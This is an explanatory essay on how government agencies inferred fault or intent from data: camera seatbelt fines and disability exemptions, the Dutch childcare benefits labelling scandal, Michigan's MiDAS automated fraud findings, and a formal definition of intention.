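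Agencies do not always protect health information well. The consultants in Queensland found that people who challenged fines had volunteered details of their health, and that these would keep accumulating in the camera unit's email inboxes unless the unit limited how long it kept them. Members of any of the unit's teams could open the emails. The unit had already had an internal case in which camera images were accessed without authorisation and disclosed. The consultants recommended narrower access and regular audits, which any register of disabled people would also need from the start.

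Using software to detect disability automatically is the worst of the options, even though it would remove the paperwork. Like age estimation, it would have to scan everybody, and it would still miss chronic pain and most mental illness. It would also produce guesses about people's health that they had never agreed to and might never see. Even in the easiest case, a visible wheelchair, detecting it would not show how long its user needs to get into a car.

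Prior registration works best when a condition is stable and the rule applies repeatedly. London's Congestion Charge, a daily fee for driving in the centre, offers a way to link exemptions, which belong to people, to the number plates that cameras read. Blue Badge holders can register up to two vehicles for an exemption and need not own either. A seatbelt register could work similarly, with a reviewer checking the listed plates before issuing a notice. Someone without an exemption might occasionally benefit from riding in a listed car, but this seems tolerable. Registration cannot help a person who fell ill last week, however, and annual renewal is a needless burden for somebody whose condition will never improve.

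Later review can deal with unexpected cases, and people the cameras never catch don't have to do anything. But it puts the work on the person who is ill. Fines Victoria lets people claim a medical exemption after a camera fine, and the Tasmanian Government tells exempt people to contact the police once a notice arrives. This is a nuisance for one notice but a serious burden for four or 36, so after a successful claim the agency should at least check all of that person's other notices.

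Western Australia and Queensland already have people review every flagged image before a notice goes out. In Queensland, the supplier checks the image once and the government unit checks it twice more, but all the reviewers see the same photograph. A fourth check would not reveal a certificate that the photograph does not show. The Queensland Audit Office's *Report 2* acknowledged this human review but still told the department to carry out a full assessment of the system's ethical risks.

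The check would be more useful if, before imposing a penalty, the agency sent the photograph with a short letter asking whether an exemption applied or whether a disability explained what the photograph showed. Exempt people could reply with a copy of the certificate, and the agency could offer to register it for next time. This would delay every penalty by a few weeks, and the agency would need to ask for evidence in doubtful cases. For car parks and exams, it is often simpler to give everyone more time or to stop flagging eye movements, so that nobody has to disclose anything.

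A register of seatbelt exemptions would help Figomnari only if her client's doctor certified that the client should not wear a belt, and the client may well be safer wearing one. A letter after the first photograph would at least have given Figomnari a chance to explain what her job involves.

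## How the Dutch tax authority presumed intent from a sum of money

Western Australia can fine a support worker for a client's seatbelt without claiming that she did anything on purpose, but the Dutch tax authority had to find intent or gross negligence (*opzet* or *grove schuld*) before it could deny parents an affordable plan for repaying childcare benefit. Official translations render the term as "malice/gross negligence". *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, states that the authority applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. Staff often inferred intent or gross negligence from the size of a debt or of an error on a form.

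### Benefits paid on a forecast

The Netherlands has paid childcare allowance since 2005. Parents arrange care with a centre or a registered childminder, and the state pays part of the cost, contributing more for families with lower incomes. Because parents need the money while the care is going on, the tax authority pays monthly advances based on figures the parents supply, then works out the correct amount after the year ends.

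These forecasts are often wrong because a parent works extra shifts, a child starts school, or a childminder provides fewer hours than planned. The Belastingdienst's *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017), an instruction for the authority's own staff, says that about a third of recipients had to repay all or part of their benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Uw vragen over opzet/grove schuld* (2019), a memo from finance ministry officials to their junior minister, puts the number of repayment demands at roughly two million a year. Because repayment was so common, a debt alone was weak evidence that a recipient had been dishonest.

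In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect awards. Officials therefore had a financial reason to look for all errors, including honest ones.

### All or nothing

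If a parent could not prove that they had paid the full cost of a year's childcare, the authority usually set that year's allowance at zero and demanded back everything it had paid out. It did the same for administrative errors such as a missing signature.

One parent owed a childminder €9,275 for the year and could show payments of €7,276. The authority reclaimed the entire advance because of the missing €1,999. In December 2012 the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld that decision. The court's later review of its own record, *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), concedes that the judgment gave no reasons for requiring full payment. The judges had relied on earlier cases in which parents could prove little or no payment.

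The rule had some rationale, because the allowance is a contribution to costs, and parents who pay nothing themselves have little reason to object if a childminder bills for too many hours. In the 2012 case, the childminder had agreed to return the parent's share as a gift. But reclaiming the parent's share, or a proportionate part of the allowance, would have dealt with that problem.

In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid their share. The State Advocate advised that each case deserved its own assessment and that a partial allowance was possible, though the strict reading was "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading, knowing that it had an alternative.

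The usual case for reclaiming money without proof of fault was weak here, because the all-or-nothing approach also made parents repay money they had spent on real childcare. Families with the lowest incomes generally faced the largest demands because they had received the largest allowances.

### Suspicion of whole groups

In 2013 the authority set up a team called CAF to pursue childcare agencies suspected of organising fraud. If the team suspected an agency, the authority could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it and then check each family's paperwork very strictly. Senior officials described the approach as "80% wrong/20% correct", meaning that they expected a fifth of the parents to be innocent. The House of Representatives inquiry found no figures to support this ratio. Even if it was accurate, officials were knowingly putting innocent families through the process. In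 2015 they listed this "dilemma" as an issue to raise with politicians, but it later disappeared from the list.

The best-known case, CAF 11, affected nearly 300 families. Investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the authority kept treating the parents as suspects. An advisory committee concluded in November 2019 that the authority had shown "institutional bias". Officials had suspected these parents because they were caught up in the investigation, without evidence about what each had done.

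From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications on several dozen indicators, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found its use discriminatory. The model only selected applications for checking. It did not set anyone's allowance at zero or determine that a parent had acted on purpose, though people often remember the scandal as the work of an algorithm.

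*Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the central government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, examined the model's effects. The auditors sampled 25 letters sent after selection by the childcare model and 25 sent after selection by its housing counterpart. None of the letters they could consult asked for more evidence than usual, and none led to harsher treatment of a request for a repayment plan. The sample was small, and the auditors did not consider whether repeated selection was itself a burden. The model could also do harm indirectly, since a parent might later receive the label for not answering the resulting letters.

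### How staff recognised intent

The benefits policy defined intent as knowingly and willingly doing something or failing to do it. This included knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a breach, which resembles recklessness in the Model Penal Code. The policy defined gross negligence as blame bordering on intent, such as culpable sloppiness or serious neglect, but added that a grossly negligent person "should or could" reasonably have understood that their conduct might lead to too high a benefit. Almost anyone who forgets to report a pay rise could have understood that, so the addition covered much of the ordinary carelessness that the definition seemed to exclude.

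The Belastingdienst's *Richtlijnen verwijtbaarheid kinderopvangtoeslag* (2015) told staff to investigate thoroughly and to treat its criteria as guidelines, "not fixed yardsticks". It included a cautionary example in which staff had labelled a woman who seemed to work too little for the childcare hours she claimed, and had reclaimed her whole advance. She had already sent proof that she was also a full-time student, and the authority turned out to have paid her too little.

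Other parts of the guidance made the label hard to avoid. Staff could apply it to a parent who claimed far too many hours all year and never reported a change. If a parent had reported many changes, staff could conclude that the parent understood the system, so any errors suggested gross carelessness or even intent. If a parent did not answer requests for information, staff were to assume that no childcare had taken place and apply the label. But parents may not answer because they have moved house, cannot understand official Dutch or are too frightened of the debt to open the letter.

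By August 2017 the authority did have fixed yardsticks. Under the Belastingdienst's instruction of that month, each of the following counted as intent or gross negligence:

- a difference of €10,000 or more between forecast and actual income in one year, or of €5,000 or more in several years;
- a difference of more than 40 hours of childcare a month for at least three months, for parents claiming between 120 and 230 hours;
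- a difference of more than 20 hours a month for at least three months, for parents claiming 120 hours or fewer.

The instruction described intent and gross negligence as a "grey area" that required thorough investigation, but it prohibited staff from requesting any information. They could look up changes of address, earlier years' records and the account that had received the money. Those checks would have caught some mistakes but could not show whether a parent had expected a promotion or thought the childminder would report the hours.

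A large discrepancy can be good evidence of intent. One of the instruction's model accusations concerns a person whose allowance was based on an income of €24,828 but who went on to earn €62,156. Most people would expect such a rise to affect an income-related benefit. But the same threshold could also apply to a couple who each earned €5,000 more than forecast, or a self-employed parent whose largest client paid just before the end of the year.

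The instruction also equated "gross carelessness" with intent, although the official definition treated it as a form of gross negligence. This mattered because when someone was found to have acted with intent, staff had to enter them in FSV, the authority's register of suspected fraud.

The Ministerie van Financiën memo quotes the reasons given to five labelled parents. One had not proved paying the full cost of childcare on time, which the tax authority treated as gross carelessness. The passage quoted from another decision explains how advances work and says parents must report changes, but doesn't mention anything this parent did. The officials nevertheless wrote that the five decisions showed how individual each case was. Clerical staff drafted such reasons, a slightly more senior colleague checked them, and the parent had no warning before the refusal arrived. Staff recalled applying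 the label in about two-thirds of the cases they assessed.

### One debt under two plans

Suppose a family owes €12,000 and can spare €100 a month after essential costs. Under the personal repayment plan, the authority sets the monthly payment at what the family can afford, so the family pays €2,400 over 24 months. The authority then stops actively collecting the other €9,600, although for three more years it can keep one-off tax refunds and back payments of benefits to reduce the debt.

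The label leaves the family with only the standard plan, which requires it to repay the whole debt within 24 months. That comes to €500 a month, five times what the family can afford, so it will probably fall behind almost immediately. The authority can then take money from wages and current benefits, seize a car or force the sale of a home. The family can ask the authority to leave it a minimum income, but only if it knows that this is an option.

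The computer system limited forced collection to eight years. At €100 a month for all eight years, the family would pay €9,600, four times as much as under the personal plan, and would still owe €2,400. Larger debts were worse. One mother of five, whose case reached the Council of State in 2019, faced a demand for €34,566, which would mean payments of about €1,440 a month under the standard plan.

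The label was not officially a penalty, so the authority could apply it without a penalty's safeguards. Before fining someone for intent or gross negligence, officials had to get an assessment by two teams, announce the fine and offer a hearing. According to the Ministerie van Financiën memo, they seldom did so because it was too much work, and they imposed an average of about 120 such fines a year. Courts also seemed to require stronger grounds for a fine than for refusing a personal plan. But the refusal could cost the family in the example thousands of euros more than the personal plan.

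### Thirteen days in February 2016

Staff did not assess every request for a personal plan. Below a certain amount they granted it without asking about blame, and above that amount they looked for intent or gross negligence. The Auditdienst Rijk report traces how the amount changed for childcare debts:

| Period | Childcare debt | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | More than €1,500 per demand | Staff assessed blame |
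| 5 to 9 February 2016 | More than €5,000 for one year, or €20,000 in total | Staff assessed blame |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | More than €3,000 for one year | Staff applied the label without assessment |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | More than €10,000 for one year | Staff assessed blame |

In February 2016, a parent who owed €4,000 for one year and had no earlier finding of intent could be treated differently depending on the day staff handled the request for a payment plan, even if the parent's conduct stayed the same. On 1 February, staff would have assessed whether the parent was to blame. On 8 February, they would have granted the plan without assessing blame. On 12 February, they would have labelled the parent automatically, and on 25 February they would again have granted the plan.

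A memo proposed the February rule to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for personal plans. Minutes of the collection centre's management team record that staff would presume blame above €3,000 and send a letter without investigating further or giving reasons. The same rule covered debts for the other benefits once they totalled €5,000. On 16 February the management team asked that legal specialists check any plan for speeding up work and that citizens suffer no disadvantage from it, but staff kept applying the rule for another six days.

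About 990 people received the label in that period. For some 920 of them, the only explanation on file was a reference to the management team's decision. That decision explains why staff were sending letters quickly, but it is not evidence of what any of those people had known or intended.

The other thresholds were more lenient towards people with smaller debts, who could get a payment plan without questions. Raising the amount to €10,000 must have spared a great many people. But since the poorest families received the largest allowances, a high threshold directed scrutiny towards them, as the ministry's officials eventually acknowledged. Debts below the thresholds could also be labelled. The auditors found labels on debts below €1,500, and from April 2018 staff assessing a debt above €10,000 could extend the label to smaller childcare debts from other years, even if those had a different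 cause.

### Automatic refusals of debt settlement

Parents with debts to several creditors could turn to a debt counsellor, who would ask each creditor what the parent owed and then propose a settlement. Dutch law generally requires this step before a court will consider the statutory scheme for clearing debts, so a creditor who refuses to cooperate can delay both the settlement and the court scheme.

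From March 2015 the tax authority used a program to answer these enquiries. If the debt exceeded a set amount, the program sent the counsellor an overview of the debts and reasons for refusing a settlement, without any employee looking at the case. The amount was €3,000 in March, €7,500 in April and €10,000 from June. A note about fraud on the person's file also triggered a refusal and, from November, so did an administrative fine. The letters cited blameworthy conduct or a lack of good faith, which are claims about the debtor's character as well as their finances.

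In 2016 the authority gave staff a larger role by having the program refer debts of intermediate size to an employee, who saw a pop-up window listing possible grounds for refusal and chose whether to include them. From June 2016, this range was €7,000 to €19,500 for childcare debts. Above the range, refusals remained automatic. Nobody recorded which letters an employee had considered, so the auditors could not separate human decisions from automatic ones.

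Under a July 2018 policy change, blame could no longer be the sole or main reason for refusing a settlement. Staff were supposed to ask whether the person was offering as much as they could pay, but nobody updated the program. In December 2019 the authority raised the upper limit for childcare debts to €100,000, which in practice ended automatic refusals on that ground.

Counsellors could ask the authority to reconsider, but many may have seen little point once it had accused their client of bad faith in a letter. In 2021 the authority began analysing about 400,000 of these overviews to find wrongful refusals.

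### Software, office rules, statute and courts

Software explains only part of what went wrong. Staff could have sent the February labels without computers, because managers had already decided what staff should conclude. The debt settlement program did more harm on its own, because it sent accusations that no employee had read and kept applying the old policy for more than a year after the government changed it.

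The regulation that excluded people from the personal payment plan required intent or gross negligence, and did not mention debts of €3,000 or income differences of €10,000. Staff introduced such thresholds through office rules, mainly to keep their workload manageable. For most of the thresholds, the Auditdienst Rijk could not establish whether senior managers had approved them, and it found no record of anyone checking whether they were lawful. A 2019 memo to the junior minister gave both 2017 and mid-2016 as the starting date of the €10,000 threshold, while the auditors dated it to February 2016. Many of the people applying the rules were new or temporary workers who knew little about debt collection.

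Parliament and the cabinet made the consequences harsher. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory branch recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the benefit rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined because exceptions would slow a system that had to process huge numbers of payments, and parliament passed the law without the clause. The law also required people to repay the reclaimed amount "in its entirety", which the authority and the courts took to mean that officials could not reduce it.

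The courts could have corrected that reading much earlier. From 2009 to 2020, the Council of State ruled in about 1,600 childcare benefit cases, around 1,000 of which concerned an allowance set at zero. In roughly 100 other cases, the parties settled, often after judges suggested that the parent's evidence was better than the authority had thought. In its review, the Council admits that because these cases were settled, few people outside the courtroom learned that the authority's decisions had failed. Parents and their lawyers saw a long series of defeats.

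In April 2019 the court ruled that failing to pay the full cost of childcare on time was not, by itself, intent or gross negligence, and that officials had to consider all the circumstances. The authority left its 2017 instruction unchanged because it considered the instruction a general document that did not conflict with the ruling. Staff made about 400 more assessments by early November.

The court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings on 23 October 2019. The first concerned a mother who could not prove about 14 per cent of her childcare costs for 2014 (€2,174.30 of €15,769) and roughly half of her costs for 2015. The court held that the law permitted a partial allowance for the costs a parent had paid. It also required the authority to weigh the consequences for the family, which could not be out of proportion to the purpose of the decision.

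The second ruling concerned the mother of five told to repay €34,566. The childminder agency had received all the money directly, and hardly any of the agreed care had taken place. A court had convicted two people over false applications, including hers. The judges decided that the law did not oblige the authority to reclaim the full amount, and that doing so from a victim of the fraud was disproportionate.

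The court presented its change of mind as a response to the severe financial effects on families. Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, told the House of Representatives inquiry that the judges should have admitted they had misinterpreted the law on the amount of the allowance. He found their earlier position on reclaiming money easier to understand, because he thought the law on that was stricter. His criticism seems fair, because the passage on the amount had not changed and the State Advocate had seen room for partial payments ten years earlier.

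### Correcting the record

On 8 November 2019 the authority stopped checking for intent or gross negligence when people asked for a personal plan, unless they had a final fine for serious misconduct or had been criminally prosecuted. This exception was sensible because both procedures gave the person a chance to answer the accusation.

A check of a random sample in 2020 found that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by that year's standards. In some cases there was no clear evidence of intent or gross negligence, and in others staff had failed to record a proper reason or to tell the parent what it was. Some of those parents may still have cheated, but the authority could no longer show which ones, and it had imposed the consequences on all of them.

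The House of Representatives committee reported in December 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. It found that officials had told ministers little about how they applied the label until parliament pressed for answers in late 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. In February 2024, a second, broader parliamentary inquiry into anti-fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It also blamed all three branches of the state, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again because the underlying problems remained.

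Dutch law now gives officials more room to respond to mistakes. Since July 2020 the benefits law has contained a hardship clause and an express power to reduce a repayment demand when the full sum would be disproportionate. Unlike France's right to error, these provisions leave parents largely dependent on an official's judgement of the circumstances. The General Administrative Law Act forbids an administrative fine if the person is not to blame for the breach. This rule already existed when the authority was labelling parents, but it did not help them because the label was not a fine.

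Compensation began with the CAF 11 families, 280 of whom had received money by Christmas 2019. A year later, the government promised €30,000 to each parent wronged in the wider scandal, after only a light initial check. In their response to the 2021 audit, the authority's directors said the compensation schemes were open to people who had had at least €1,500 in childcare allowance reclaimed. Of the 920 people labelled without a reason in February 2016, 587 were by then in the recovery operation. The other 333 were waiting for a new scheme covering benefits other than childcare allowance.

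If, say, 20,000 parents received €30,000 each without good reason, the mistaken payments would total €600 million. Even errors on that scale would not show that the labels were justified, because many parents qualified for compensation on other grounds and may never have been labelled. Some overpayment was also a predictable result of the light check, which the government chose so that people it had wrongly accused would not have to wait years and prove their honesty again.

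A stricter check would have needed evidence that the authority often did not have. The auditors found hardly any documents on how staff had applied the thresholds before 2016. The authority had cleared out its files in 2018 to comply with privacy law.

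## How Michigan's unemployment system decided who had lied

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency inferred intent from unanswered questionnaires, whereas Dutch tax officials often inferred it from the size of a debt. For almost two years, the agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), do this automatically. MiDAS cost $47 million and went live in October 2013. It could take a case from a mismatch in the records to the seizure of a tax refund without any employee reading the file.

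The agency had been under financial pressure. Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, and that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

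### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

The clearest account of the process is *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued in December 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. Judge David Lawson described the system, MiDAS, as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", branching rules that the agency supplied and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into code.

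The program first compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. It could flag a claim if the two differed on wages or on why the job had ended, which matters because people who quit are usually not entitled to benefits. The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen to deal with the agency online, or 14 if they used the mail.

If no reply arrived in time, the program recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. Some replies led to the same finding, even when the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose. Lawson noted that the program could not determine whether a person had meant to mislead the agency.

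Two notices followed, with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other accused the claimant of deception without explaining why the agency thought it was deliberate. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the program demanded the money and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took the rest from the claimant's wages.

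Michigan's fraud penalties applied only to people who intentionally, not just carelessly, made a false statement, misrepresented the facts or concealed important information to obtain benefits. The penalty was twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

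Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund holding these penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

### The questionnaire

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, gave the wording of the questions as the claimants alleged it. The first began "Did you intentionally provide false information to obtain benefits" and required a yes or no. The second was "Why did you believe you were entitled to benefits?"

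The second question had eight possible answers. Claimants could say that they needed the money, that they had not yet received any pay when they claimed, that they had entered net pay instead of gross, or that someone else had reported or filed for them. They could also choose "I thought my employer reported my earnings for me", "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason", or "Other".

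Most of these answers describe honest mistakes, which should have ruled out fraud. The claimants alleged that any affirmative answer led to a fraud finding, but Lawson, who had seen more evidence, wrote that only certain answers did. The second question was also worded as if the claimant had been wrong about being entitled to benefits. Somebody who had reported everything correctly could tick only "Other".

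Claimants could add a statement and evidence, but they had little idea what to send because the form did not explain what the agency suspected. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (March 2021) quotes the form's covering text, which mentioned a "question of eligibility and/or qualification" and said that without a reply the agency would decide on "available information". Unlike an older form, it did not describe the allegation or warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding.

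CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to make fraud findings, which the staff considered too punitive. It suggested removing some answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment resulted from a mistake. It also recommended clearer wording and having a human examiner review the program's proposed decisions, but the agency did not follow that part of the advice.

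### How an honest claimant could become a fraudster

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits depended on weekly earnings. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it could spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income.

Suppose an electrician earns $1,300 a week for the first eight weeks of a quarter and then loses the job. For the remaining five weeks the electrician earns nothing, reports this, and receives $362 a week in benefits, or $1,810 in all. The employer reports wages of $10,400 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that comes to $800 a week, so the electrician seems to have hidden $800 in each of the five weeks without work.

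When the questionnaire reaches the electrician's online account a year later, the electrician has a new job and no longer checks the account. After ten days without a reply, the program records fraud. The agency demands the $1,810 back and adds a $7,240 penalty, although the electrician's reports were accurate.

This method seems to have produced the notice that the agency sent to Khadija Cole, another of the five claimants. The notice listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014 and treated the whole $362 she had received each week as an overpayment. Her case is less clear because she later admitted fraud in a settlement. But the settlement let her clear a debt of $21,569.83 by paying $7,523.83, and an innocent person might have accepted those terms too.

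Robert Kester's innocence is much clearer. Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly told the agency that he had quit his job in August 2013. The agency refused him benefits, as it normally would when someone quits, and MiDAS then produced a fraud finding against him. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, reports that a judge threw out the finding in April 2014. The agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud.

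### What the error figures measure

Michigan Public reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. That figure is a count of accusations, and some of them were correct. The percentages that people usually quote alongside it come from smaller or different groups of cases:

| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-decided cases in the agency's first review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% reversed |
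| Computer-decided cases in the final review, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% reversed |
| Cases the computer referred to an investigator, final review, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% reversed |
| Fraud findings that claimants appealed, 2016 state audit | Not reported | 8% upheld |

In the first review, staff overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462, which is the source of the 93 per cent figure (Associated Press, 2017). Applying that rate to all 53,633 cases would exaggerate the errors, because the first review covered only cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. This total is higher than 53,633, probably because the agency was counting cases differently by then. The agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784, or 70 per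 cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have been overpaid. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much but had not intended fraud. If that is right, the high error rates apply to the finding of intent, not the finding of overpayment. The agency had an interest in presenting its mistakes this way, but people can be overpaid without committing fraud. Staff also reversed some findings because they couldn't get weekly wages from an employer, which may have cleared a few people who had lied.

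FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* describes the state audit that produced the 8 per cent figure. Judges reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 per cent. Cases that were sent back are still undecided, so not all of these people can be counted as innocent. People who appealed also knew of the accusation and thought it worth fighting, so their cases were probably stronger than average. The agency also did badly in appeals that did not involve fraud, winning only 21 per cent. Still, the appeals are the only one of these measures that did not rely on the agency checking its own work.

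Carr writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That number may come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives about 40,000 as the number of people whose cases were under review. The agency later upheld some of those findings.

### Bad records, silence and rules for staff

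Some accusations resulted from bad data. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a scanning system that MiDAS could not read, and a judge later reversed the fraud finding against him. CSG warned in 2014 that documents supporting older cases were often no longer available. Spreading wages over a quarter did even more damage because it turned accurate reports into false data. By May 2017 it accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in cases where staff had been involved. By then the US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice.

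Better records would have protected Kester, Gazza and the electrician, but not someone who had made an honest mistake and then missed the questionnaire. Two of the five claimants said the agency had sent it to addresses they had left. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Claimants were responsible for keeping their contact details up to date, so they were partly at fault for missing the questionnaire, but that is a different fault from lying to obtain money.

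Silence is good evidence of lying only if liars are much more likely than other people to stay silent. Suppose that 1,000 claimants have a mismatch on file and 100 of them lied. If 80 per cent of the liars ignore the questionnaire, and 60 per cent of the others do too, the silent group contains 80 liars and 540 people who did not lie, and MiDAS would have found all 620 guilty of fraud. The chance that a silent person lied is about 13 per cent, barely higher than the 10 per cent for all 1,000 claimants.

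The agency needed a way to handle people who never replied, or anyone could have blocked an inquiry by ignoring it. It could have used the other evidence to decide whether it had overpaid them, reclaimed any overpayment, and left the question of fraud until it had evidence of intent. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees. He wanted findings to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence".

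The agency inferred fraud from Gregory Saltzman's failure to register for work. That failure should have stopped his benefits, but the agency kept paying him and later accused him of fraud. The judge thought this evidence so weak that it would have been funny in a less serious case, because failing to register could only have hurt his claim.

Human review would have caught some of these errors only if staff had been free to disagree with the rules. Agency employees also made fraud findings, but they used the same logic trees as the program, which required them to treat silence as fraud. The lower reversal rate in cases with an investigator suggests that investigators helped, although the program may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

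It was also hard to tell who had decided a case. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in the lawsuit. But each step in the file had the label "batch", used for automatic changes, and the steps took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Switching off the automatic findings

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. The next month a federal official warned her that fraud findings required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation, and that an automated system could not make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. Michigan law, however, already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine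 claims and establish the facts. The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

The agency reviewed its earlier findings under a settlement of the federal lawsuit *Zynda v. Arwood*. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting any of the debts that staff had not individually reviewed and affirmed (Associated Press, 2017). By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

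A refund did not compensate people who had lost a home or gone bankrupt in the meantime. A class action begun in the state courts in 2015, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for such losses. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled first on whether the claimants had sued in time and then on whether they could seek damages at all. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

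The five claimants in *Cahoo* had less success. The Sixth Circuit let their case proceed in 2019, assuming their allegations were true. In 2021 Lawson held that the questionnaire fell far short of what the Constitution required, but he dismissed one claimant's case because the evidence showed no constitutional injury. In June 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the Sixth Circuit held that the last two officials in the case, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, were immune.

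By then the evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The state had sent them notices with a right of appeal and had taken money only months or years later. The judges knew of no earlier case that clearly prohibited this, and they did not decide whether it was constitutional. They gave a good deal of weight to appeal rights, though a person who never saw the notice could not use them. Claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

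### Too few penalties

Fraud penalties became rare once staff had to make the findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) reports that in 2018 the agency opened 4,506 investigations into unreported pay and similar issues and imposed $36,756 in penalties. That total was about $8,000 more than the penalty it had once demanded from Cahoo alone. Lower unemployment probably explains some of the fall, and staff may have become cautious after the scandal. Penalties rose again after the pandemic, to almost $12.5 million for part of 2023.

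In December 2023 the state's auditors criticised the agency for imposing too few penalties. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, published by a free-market think tank, reports that the agency might have missed $840 million in penalties. Penalties were missing or wrong in 84 per cent of a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency also paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some from people in prison.

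These criticisms are compatible with the earlier ones. In 2013 the agency had programmed MiDAS to impose penalties without evidence of intent. During the pandemic it did not program the system to impose them on claims for new federal benefits, even when the claimant had deliberately lied. The agency said that adding the necessary rules would have slowed urgent payments. It probably could not have collected much of the $840 million anyway, since criminal groups using stolen identities committed a large part of the pandemic fraud.

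The agency blamed many of its difficulties on its ageing software. In November 2022 it chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS, and according to Carr, it expected the new system to be working by 2025. In the meantime it asked for changes to MiDAS so that the old system could impose the missing penalties.

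## Can software tell a deliberate act from an accident?

MiDAS applied fixed rules to unanswered questionnaires, so its failure is weak evidence about newer software, which can analyse a video or a claimant's written explanation. But that software still has to infer whether the person acted deliberately, because no sensor records intent.

Suppose three shoppers at a self-checkout each put a £6 block of cheese in the bag without scanning it. The first wants to save £6. The second notices that the cheese hasn't scanned but is about to miss a bus. The third is sure the scanner beeped. An overhead camera might record the same footage for all three. Telling them apart means working out what each one believed and wanted, and what else each could have done.

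### A definition of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention precisely enough for a computer to apply. They describe a person's state of mind by the probability the person gives to each way the world might be (Pr) and the value the person puts on each result (u). On their definition, a person intended an act if they did it, had at least one alternative, and expected to do at least as well by it as by any alternative. In symbols, for every alternative a′:

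Σ Pr(s) × [u(a, s) − u(a′, s)] ≥ 0

Here a is the act, and the sum covers every situation s that the person thinks possible. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative to the movement, so they do not intend it.

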